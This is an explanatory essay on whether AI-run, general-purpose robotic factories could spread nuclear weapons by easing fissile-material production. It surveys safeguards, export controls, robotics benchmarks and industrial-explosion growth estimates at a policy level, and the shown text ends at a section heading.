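# Would general-purpose robotic industry put nuclear weapons manufacturing within wide reach?

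## Why is fissile material the main barrier to nuclear weapons?

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which atomic nuclei split and release neutrons that split further nuclei. Few materials can sustain that reaction fast enough to explode. In practice, weapons rely on two, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, commonly called fissile material. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a country that wants them has to build and run industrial plants that most countries have never had. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, likewise describes the shortage of such material as the main constraint in its explainer *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009).

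Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. More than eighty years after the first bombs, the number of nuclear states is still small partly because of treaties, alliances and lack of interest, but the difficulty of making fissile material has given all of these time to have an effect.

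The difficulty of producing fissile material lies mostly in manufacturing. Uranium is common in rock and soil, but a would-be nuclear state usually lacks the plant to make fissile material from it, and the industry to build that plant. A general-purpose robotic industry would consist of factories whose AI-run machines can switch between many products without skilled human labour. If such factories could make almost anything, including more of themselves, then many firms, small states or even AI systems might be able to make equipment that only a few countries can make today. Whether that would put nuclear weapons within wide reach depends on how much of the present barrier is a shortage of equipment.

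### Enrichment and reprocessing

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the same element with a different mass) that a weapon needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while weapon-grade material is generally above 90 per cent. The usual legal threshold for highly enriched uranium is 20 per cent. Separating the two isotopes is difficult and expensive because they are so alike chemically, and the Union of Concerned Scientists considers this the main barrier on the uranium route. Nearly all enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines linked in large numbers into cascades. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material. Wood and colleagues point out that enough centrifuge capacity to fuel one commercial reactor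 could produce highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

Making plutonium for a weapon requires a reactor and a way to reprocess its fuel. Plutonium forms in the fuel while the reactor runs and stays mixed into the spent fuel until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Separating one element from another is easier than separating isotopes, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. In an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, members of the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) conclude that every state operating a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce weapons-usable material. That capability varies widely, and a state with a power reactor but no reprocessing plant cannot extract the plutonium in its spent fuel.

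The world already has large stocks of both materials. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the total at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Roughly 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. States without nuclear weapons held an estimated 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and owned about 47 tonnes of plutonium, nearly all of it Japan's. Fissile material is therefore scarce because access to it is limited. In principle, a state or a terrorist group could steal it instead of making it, but robotic factories are relevant to making it.

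### Why governments watch production more closely than assembly

Turning fissile material into a deliverable weapon, which specialists call weaponisation, is also demanding, but it is much harder for outsiders to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that weaponisation can take place in small laboratories or at dispersed sites, whereas enrichment and reprocessing tend to need large installations or give off detectable emissions. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the production of fissile material, which is both a constraint on a weapons programme and a warning that one exists.

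In a recent example, North Korea unveiled a new enrichment plant in June 2026, but state media did not disclose its location. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026), the plant is probably in the Yongbyon nuclear complex, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had already been monitoring the construction of a building much like North Korea's two other known enrichment plants. Satellite images show that construction began in December 2024, and it continued despite the monitoring.

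Fissile material can also be counted. A state cannot have more weapons than its material allows, so an estimate of its stock gives an upper limit on its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda base their warhead figures partly on such estimates. No comparable estimate exists for design work or a weapons team's skills.

Outsiders have never been able to see all production of fissile material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run an extensive secret nuclear programme that the inspection system had largely missed. Wood and colleagues warned in 2008 that centrifuge plants are much easier to hide than the reactors and older enrichment plants that governments had come to expect. If production became both easier and less conspicuous, detection would depend more on spotting weaponisation, the stage that is least visible to outsiders.

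### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers

Three layers of restraint developed around this bottleneck. The central legal commitment is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 states parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) commit to pursuing disarmament, and all parties keep access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is under strain, though its legal obligations are unaffected. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the five-yearly review of the treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in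 a row to do so.

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check whether states that have promised not to build weapons are keeping their nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors visit declared sites, fit seals and cameras, and compare operating records with what they find. Wood and colleagues note that safeguards cannot physically stop a state from diverting material, but can deter it through the prospect of detection early enough for governments to respond. How early detection must come depends on how quickly the state could turn fuel into weapons material, so the speed of production is itself a safeguards problem.

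After the Iraqi discovery, the IAEA sought wider powers, and member states agreed on a voluntary Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 182 of them had comprehensive agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. Of those 182 states, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states, including any undeclared material, remained in peaceful activities. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that the agency was still evaluating another 63. Most of the remaining countries have little nuclear industry in which to hide anything, but assurance about undeclared activity matters most when an industry could build a plant from scratch.

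Inspectors in Iran have lost the access they need to verify its stockpile of enriched uranium. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported in November that the IAEA had not entered the sites hit by Israel and the United States since the strikes of June 2025. The agency could not verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which its guidelines say inspectors should check every month. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that this amount could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant held any nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that four Western governments pressed Iran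 to readmit inspectors at a meeting of the agency's board a week later. Iran has said that normal inspections cannot resume under threat of attack.

Export control is the remaining layer. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using technology that other countries had transferred for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. This group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments. Its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own law and decides its own licence applications, and the group makes no collective decisions on sales.

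The group works from two lists, described in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The Trigger List covers nuclear material and goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as enrichment and reprocessing equipment. Exporting anything on this list requires safeguards in the receiving country. The other list covers dual-use goods, tools and materials, which have both civilian and weapons uses. A machine tool can shape car parts or centrifuge parts, so governments cannot ban the trade and instead license it case by case.

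In the 1980s, the suppliers' controls covered specialised nuclear equipment but not most general industrial goods. According to the group's own account, evidence emerged in the early 1990s that one NPT member, unnamed but evidently Iraq, had bought uncontrolled dual-use items and used them to build controlled equipment. In response, the suppliers adopted the dual-use list in 1992. In 2004 they added a "catch-all" provision that lets a government stop the export of an unlisted item if the buyer may want it for a nuclear weapons programme.

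Iraq had found that a country able to buy good general-purpose tools has less need to buy special-purpose ones. Governments responded by controlling more of the tools, but the controls still depended on the tools crossing a border where someone could ask for a licence. A robotic industry would pose a similar problem on a larger scale. A factory that made its own tools would give licensing officers less to examine, though materials and designs might still have to cross a border.

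### Nuclear latency

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to make them if it chose to. Scholars usually measure it by the production of fissile material, which is one more sign of where they think the barrier lies. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a state as latent if it has an operational enrichment or reprocessing capability. By that test 32 states have been latent at one time or another, while ten have obtained weapons. (The tenth is South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal and joined the NPT.)

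A looser threshold hides large differences, since separating a few grams in a laboratory is much easier than producing enough for a weapon. Lodgaard's review of a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann gives a finer count for 1939 to 2012. Thirteen countries got only as far as laboratory quantities, ten more could make enough for at least one bomb but didn't build any, and another ten acquired nuclear weapons.

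Latency is useful to a government even if it never builds a bomb. An article in War on the Rocks argues that an enrichment or reprocessing plant can bring a country within perhaps a few months of a bomb, and that this short timeline makes a threat to build one more credible. Keeping the option open under the legal cover of a civilian programme is known as hedging, and more states may soon be able to do it. According to Just Security, the Trump administration has been loosening long-standing American opposition to the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, and both South Korea and Saudi Arabia were poised in 2026 to take steps towards these capabilities. A 2026 analysis from the Singapore institute RSIS argues, however, that latency is not necessarily proliferation. Some governments want enrichment at home because they worry about fuel supplies, especially with an American ban on Russian enriched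 uranium due in 2028.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue that a new technology will spread nuclear weapons often conflate the claims that someone could make the equipment, that someone could run a working plant, and that someone would seek a weapon, though each can be true without the next.

The owner of a factory that can make sound centrifuges still needs uranium, a site, power, and people or software able to get a great many machines running together and keep them running, all before another government intervenes. Even in countries with established nuclear industries, enrichment plants can go years without producing anything. The appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter lists a plant in Japan that has produced no enriched uranium since 2019, and one in Argentina that has given no evidence of production since the government announced its reopening in 2015.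 Neither country was trying and failing to make weapons material, so the cases are weak evidence of how hard a determined state would find it, but they are a reason not to equate installed machines with output. National centrifuge programmes have often taken many years, partly because it took time to turn parts into a working plant.

A country with a working plant still chooses whether to build a weapon. Of the fourteen states on the appendix's list of significant enrichment facilities, six have no nuclear weapons: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. By Fuhrmann's count, half of the countries that could produce a bomb's worth of material went on to build nuclear weapons. That proportion would probably be lower if manufacturing were cheap and general-purpose. Until now, a government has had to want enrichment or reprocessing enough to pay for it, and some wanted it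 for weapons from the start. If the capability were a by-product of ordinary industry, far more of the countries that had it would not be seeking weapons. The number of countries that built them could still rise, because more would be able to.

Iran's intent has remained in dispute long after its ability to enrich uranium was established. It has made centrifuges and run enrichment plants, and it maintains that its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say that it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, and the argument over what it has wanted since then has continued through two rounds of air strikes.

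The claims are separate, but they affect one another. Allison and Herzog, drawing on earlier work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, treat proliferation as the product of willingness and opportunity, and add that states once put off by the complexity of the task may come to see a bomb as feasible. A robotic industry would first increase opportunity. If it did so enough, some governments that had never thought much about building a bomb might start to consider it, and their neighbours might start to worry about that possibility.

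## What is general-purpose robotic industry, and how much of it exists?

The world's factories use about 5 million industrial robots, more than twice as many as seven years ago, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China. Most industrial robots repeat motions that engineers programmed for one particular job, so these numbers are a poor guide to how much general-purpose robotic industry exists.

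Conventional automation works by making the task the same every time. Engineers settle the product design, divide the work into steps, build fixtures that hold every part in the same position, program the robot arm and adjust the line until it runs well. After that the robot needs little attention, but if the product changes, people have to redo much of the preparation. Defense One's *Could this breakthrough in robot manufacturing reshape warfare?* described the factory robots of April 2025 as limited to a set number of rigid movements, hard to adapt to new tasks, and unable to detect when they were misaligned or had made a mistake. Machine vision and easier programming are widening the range of jobs robots can do, as the federation notes, but people still do most of the preparation.

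A small machine shop is nearly the opposite of such a line. A few skilled machinists with general-purpose tools can make almost any metal part in small numbers, but the shop can make nothing without them. General-purpose robotic industry would combine the range of the machine shop with the low labour needs of the automated line.

Suppose a factory that makes water pumps receives drawings for a gearbox it has never made. Its machines would have to plan the work by choosing materials and tools, putting the operations in order and writing the programs. They would need perception to find parts that lie in unpredictable positions, and dexterity to load, fit and fasten them. If the finished gearbox ran hot, they would have to diagnose the fault and decide whether the design, a part or a machine caused it. The changeover would have to take days or weeks, without engineers rebuilding the line.

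All that would make a very flexible factory, but a self-sufficient industry would also need robots to repair the machines and make their replacement parts, including motors, bearings, sensors and cutting tools. This work could be divided among automated factories that supply one another. If the owner still needs outside technicians and imported components, export controls can restrict the suppliers.

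### The robot factory in Liuzhou

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou that it advertises as robots building robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives the planned capacity as more than 10,000 industrial humanoids a year. At one robot every ten minutes, making 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, or 209 eight-hour shifts, so the plant could do it without running overnight or unattended. Running continuously, the line would make more than 52,000 a year.

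At full speed, UBTECH's factory would finish a robot every ten minutes, though each one takes much longer to build. Every unit goes through more than four hours of testing, according to Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, so at least 24 robots would be under test at any moment.

UBTECH's own Cruzr robots unload, stack, load and carry materials at the plant, working beside human staff. Final assembly relies instead on robot arms designed to work near people, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. These manipulators take the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it, so people evidently still do some of the assembly by hand. Neither Gasgoo nor Kanchwala mentions humanoids assembling other humanoids, or the plant making the gears, motors and chips used in them. On this evidence, the robots mostly move materials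 for an assembly line that people and more conventional machines operate.

The plant is more flexible than a traditional line. It can build several models at once, and engineers can test changes on a digital replica made with Siemens software before touching the real equipment. But the models are all UBTECH robots, and switching between them is a much smaller change than switching from robots to gearboxes.

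The planned capacity is also far ahead of sales. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, which the Liuzhou line could produce in about four ordinary working weeks. Worldwide, companies sold about 7,000 in 2025, according to a federation release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely, and the federation sees no strong business case yet, particularly in industry. Most of the robots sold in 2025 went to institutions and companies that wanted them for developing AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026), so few of them were doing factory work.

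### Picking parts at Mercedes-Benz

A trial by Google DeepMind, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz is better evidence of useful work, because it took place on operating car production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line would need them. The AI model Gemini Robotics ER tracked the overall job, and a second model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a success rate of 96 per cent, but adds that the companies did not disclose how many attempts they made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

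Conventional robots have trouble with loose parts at odd angles, so this is progress in perception and handling. A 96 per cent success rate may still be low for a factory. If a product needed 17 consecutive steps, each with that chance of success and no way to recover from a mistake, only about half the attempts would succeed, and precision machines can need far more steps than that.

The calculation is pessimistic because a capable robot would notice a dropped bracket and pick it up again. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that can check whether a step has succeeded and suggest a correction. The model was 91.3 per cent accurate in tests of whether it could find the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Noticing that a step has failed is the beginning of fault diagnosis, but working out why a gearbox runs hot is a different kind of problem,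 since the cause may lie several steps back.

Dexterity is improving unevenly. Google DeepMind's previous robot model, released in July 2026, succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Assembly takes more dexterity than disassembly. Gemini Robotics 2.5 made some large gains over the earlier baseline, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Its success rate rose from 0 to 93 per cent at closing a toolbox lid and from 0 to 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

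Apollo 2 also needed a few weeks of additional training, which Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said had improved the model markedly. He said it lost little performance on the real Mercedes line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). That is quick by the standards of factory automation, but it was for a single job with one family of parts.

### Robots that need fewer lessons

Developers usually teach a robot a new task by demonstration. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a person guides the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. A factory that needed hundreds of demonstrations for each new operation would still depend heavily on human labour, though less of it would be skilled.

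In the past few months, general-purpose language models have begun to offer a way around this. They control a robot by writing and running code, and can work out a new task from instructions and a little practice. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

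The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at the task closest to factory work, fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. But no model ever got all the laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. These results are encouraging for factories, where parts are rigid and engineers can control the surroundings, but less so for maintenance, which often means reaching into cramped spaces and handling hoses and cables.

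Simulation leaves out much that goes wrong with real equipment, and results on physical robots are lower when the tasks are hard. The robotics company XDOF had a two-armed robot attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2 per cent when GPT-6.2 Astra controlled the robot, up from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope or to spread out a T-shirt, which every system had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

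On the hardest real-robot tasks in another benchmark, the best language model fully completes only one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September continued for a year, the best model would complete nine in ten, taking three minutes and $12 of computing for each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Playground sells robot evaluations and benefits from a fast-moving field, and three months is a short period from which to project a year. But XDOF's results point in the same direction, and an assessment based on the technology's performance in August 2026 would already be well out of date.

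Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to handle the movements. A factory could divide the work the same way, with a language model planning it and specialised software moving the machines.

### Precision machining without people

None of these tests measures whether a robot can work to the tolerances of a machine shop. A robot that seats a part correctly on a cart has shown that it can assemble, but the part had already been made to fit by someone or something else. This matters a great deal for nuclear proliferation, because a gas centrifuge is a precision machine, and the owner of a factory that could only assemble components would still have to find a supplier for them.

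In machining, most of the accuracy comes from the machine tool and the instruments that check the result. The robot mainly loads the blank metal and removes the finished part, so clumsy hands matter less than they would in folding laundry. The machinist's harder work is mental: writing the program that guides the tool, deciding how to hold the metal, measuring the first pieces and correcting errors.

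Once they have done all that, a machine tool can run for hours with nobody present, which is called lights-out manufacturing. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, links its further progress to AI, virtual replicas of equipment and maintenance based on predicted breakdowns. Products on sale are more modest. American Machinist's *Integrated Automation for Job Shops* (2026) describes a package for workshops that make small batches to order, in which a robot tends the machine tool but human operators set it up and control it. Brooks (2026), in *The Future of Machining*, still treats programming these tools as shop expertise, though as an area where AI use is growing rapidly. Brooks also writes, in *The Evolving Role of Machinists in Autonomous Manufacturing Environments* (September 2026), that the changes require new skills from workers.

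This evidence is thin and comes mostly from the trade press, but it consistently shows machines running unattended on jobs that people have prepared. None of it describes a workshop that can make unfamiliar precision parts without machinists.

Robots are spreading through the industry that makes machines. China's metal and machinery sector installed 78,700 of them in 2025, 44 per cent more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Installations grew faster there than in electronics or car making. The figure includes robots that load precision machine tools along with those that weld frames or stack boxes, so it is weak evidence about precision work.

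AI may improve at design and planning faster than robots improve at handling objects. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, shows a three-dimensional computer model of a car transmission that GPT-6 Astra made in ordinary design software. Factories have needed engineers for this kind of work, though a computer model is still some way from a set of parts that will mesh and last. An MIT researcher's essay, *Robot-Use Agents*, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot or other device connected to the internet, which would include many machine tools, though slow responses and doubtful reliability still limit these agents. General-purpose industry might therefore arrive through AI agents that run existing machine tools well, with fairly simple robots to load them, before humanoid robots can reliably do household tasks such as filling a dishwasher.

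Today's demonstrations are still far from general-purpose robotic industry. When an AI model writes code to control a simulated robot, errors can show up within minutes. When a factory makes a new precision machine, an error may show up only after the metal has been cut, the parts assembled and the machine run for weeks, and small errors in many parts can add up to a machine that fails. In a convincing trial, an automated factory would be given drawings for an unfamiliar precision product and would have to work without human help until the product passed independent tests. UBTECH and Mercedes-Benz attempted much less, using robots to handle known parts for known products on lines that engineers had designed.

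None of the benchmarks described here tests whether robots can repair themselves or make their own parts. Robots still depend on a long supply chain for their components, and Defense One reported in 2025 that China led the market in sensors and actuators, the devices that move a robot's joints. An American factory with capable robots might still have to import parts to keep them working.

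## How fast could an industry that builds its own machines grow?

If automated factories could supply one another with all their parts and machines, they could use their output to build more factories, and growth would compound. An industrial explosion is rapid growth of this kind, in which machines build more machines without human workers. Its speed can be expressed as a doubling time, the time a stock or an output takes to double. An industry that doubles every year is eight times as large after three years and about a thousand times as large after ten. An industry that grows at 3 per cent a year takes more than 23 years to double.

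Slow growth would leave governments decades to adjust their controls on nuclear equipment. With fast growth, a country with few people and little industry might have a large manufacturing base within several years. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates that a fully automated economy using existing production methods could double its output roughly every year. The estimate assumes AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Binder defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder does not think current systems are close to that.

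### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar made a rougher version of the argument a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They assume AI can already do most cognitive work and describe how physical production might then speed up in three stages.

At first people would still do the manual work, but AI would direct it. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones and receive instructions as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double a typical worker's output, that running every firm as well as the best ones could triple output, and that moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. Together these would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

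The threefold gain from better-run firms is the easiest part to doubt. Good firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and instructions cannot supply equipment. In a more technical essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder uses American data in which a plant near the top of its industry makes about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant, and assumes that AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between plants. The two estimates measure productivity differently, but a tenfold rise in output would also need roughly ten times the materials, and machines for all the extra workers.

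Once robots could do all the manual work, including making more robots, the number of human workers would no longer limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would then double about once a year. They base this mainly on how much manufacturers produce relative to the equipment they own. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital, so if all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. That figure is too optimistic because human labour currently accounts for roughly half the cost of production, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running automated factories day and night to outweigh this. Better management by AI might then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

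Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, at twice the average worker's pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The number of robots could not double that quickly, though, because that price is for a robot from an existing factory whose cost is spread over many years. They lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years to account for new factories and the added expense of building them quickly. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's current price.

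Both estimates need adjustments about as large as the result, and Davidson and Hadshar end their appendix with a looser figure of "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, but their makers could draw on a much larger economy for materials and equipment. In an industrial explosion, the mines, smelters and power stations would eventually have to expand at the same pace as the rest of the industry.

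### Why growth might speed up

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as manufacturers gain experience. Products tend to get cheaper as firms make more of them, a relationship known as a learning curve. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

It is uncertain how quickly costs would fall, because there is no trustworthy learning curve for robots. Davidson and Hadshar borrow figures from other industries. In the economy as a whole, production has had to double about three times to halve costs. Computer chips have improved far faster, but they are an exception. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that halving costs would take one to five doublings.

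Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. However many doublings there were, the total time would never exceed six years. No real industry can become infinitely large in six years, so some physical limit must eventually slow its growth. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that populations of very small, very advanced machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

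Energy also limits growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. The panel needs ten days to generate the energy for a replacement, which would limit how fast an economy running on such panels could grow, even if nothing else did.

These final speeds come from extrapolating learning curves far beyond the data. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that if one essential type of equipment improved more slowly than robots, it could hold back the rest. For nuclear proliferation, the early doublings matter more, since an industry would not have to grow a millionfold to equip a weapons programme.

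### Input-output tables

Binder's estimate draws on much more detailed data, in the form of an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other industry. It shows, for example, what aluminium smelters spend on electricity, ore and machining, and what aircraft makers spend on aluminium. The table is in effect a list of recipes for everything an economy produces. The figures are in dollars, but they are detailed enough to track physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, fairly closely.

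The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. American military planners then used it to study how fast industry could rearm. The US government still compiles the tables from a survey of businesses every five years. Binder uses the 2017 edition, which covers 402 industries, along with companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

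To model an automated version of this economy, Binder replaces the workers in each recipe with robots and computer chips, and treats these as two more goods for the economy to make. Robots and chips are cheap compared with the labour they replace. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour paid $30 an hour would cover its cost in six weeks. Binder says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, suggests a larger effect. If factories kept their present hours, the economy would double in a little over one year with free labour, and in just over two years if robots cost ten times as much as expected and needed ten times the computing.

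The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate how fast an economy of this kind can grow. In a simple example, a country makes only machines and power plants. Making one machine a year ties up half a machine and half a power plant. Making one power plant a year ties up two machines and half a power plant. If the country has 30 machines and 15 power plants, it can make 20 machines and 10 power plants in a year, so both stocks grow by two-thirds. Because the proportions stay the same, it can grow by two-thirds again the next year. No other mix could keep growing faster, because the country would run short of either machines or power plants.

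Binder does the same calculation for the whole economy, looking for the mix of industries that can grow together fastest. That mix has far more machinery, metal production and construction than the American economy has now, and hardly any consumer goods.

### A toy calculation

The arithmetic is simpler with only one good. Suppose each unit of capital (machines, buildings and power plants taken together) yields 0.7 units of net output a year. Net output is what remains after the economy has used up materials and replaced worn-out equipment. If the owners turn some of that output into new capital, then:

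growth rate = share reinvested × 0.7 a year

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and the formula assumes continuous reinvestment. If the owners reinvest everything, capital doubles in 0.99 years, or about 12 months. If they reinvest half and consume the rest, it doubles in about 24 months.

Before construction delays, the technical version puts maximum growth at 0.79 a year, or a doubling time of about ten and a half months. An economy that reinvests half its output would grow half as fast and double in about 21 months. Binder's figure is 20 months, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

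The toy calculation also assumes that new capital starts producing at once. In reality, machines entering service today come from output produced months or years ago, when the economy was smaller. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a formula by which a six-month delay on all new capital would lengthen the toy economy's doubling time from 12 months to between 15 and 16, and a two-year delay would lengthen it to about 24. Binder expects robot crews to put up most structures in three to six months, citing the 168 days Tesla took to build its Shanghai factory. With such delays included, the economy in Binder's full model still doubles in well under two years.

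The technical version shows how the estimate changes as Binder adds more of these complications. The figures below assume that factories run about as intensively as they could in a national emergency.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and chips replace workers, and all output is reinvested | 0.79 | 10–11 months |
| Construction delays and costlier mining and energy as well | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
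| Consumption as well | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

If factories ran every hour of every week, the last two doubling times would fall to nine months and 1.2 years. The allowance for mining and energy is there because fast growth would use up the best ores and most of the cheap oil. Minerals make little difference to the result, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output, but energy matters more. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one.

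### The first few years

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The existing economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few robots, and too few of the machine tools needed to build more robots. In the two-good country, this is like starting with 15 machines and 30 power plants. The country would do best to make mostly machines at first, and its power supply would barely grow until the machines caught up.

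In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Growth is slow at first because power generation is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital to expand. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Meanwhile, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods, and more people might work in factories for a while.

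Binder's forecast therefore already includes slow growth in electricity, which delays the yearly doublings by several years. A government that wanted only certain kinds of industry could divert power from other uses, so slow growth in electricity would hinder it less. National averages are a poor guide to how quickly such a government could expand its machine-building.

### Old recipes

The 2017 tables describe factories designed around human workers, so Binder argues that they underestimate how fast an economy without human workers could grow. Automated firms would not need offices, canteens or payroll departments, and removing these raises the growth rate to about 0.88 a year, even with construction delays. If machine labour were cheap, firms could also return to older methods that used more workers and less equipment. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might suit a robot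 economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. With further changes, such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

Removing the offices is the most convincing of these changes, and the one Binder is most confident about. The others require extrapolating far beyond the data. Estimates of how firms trade labour for equipment come from small changes in wages, and Binder applies them to a fall of more than 90 per cent. Older methods may work for steel and cement, but going back to the equipment of 1947 would not help a factory make precision machinery.

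### Tasks that only people can do

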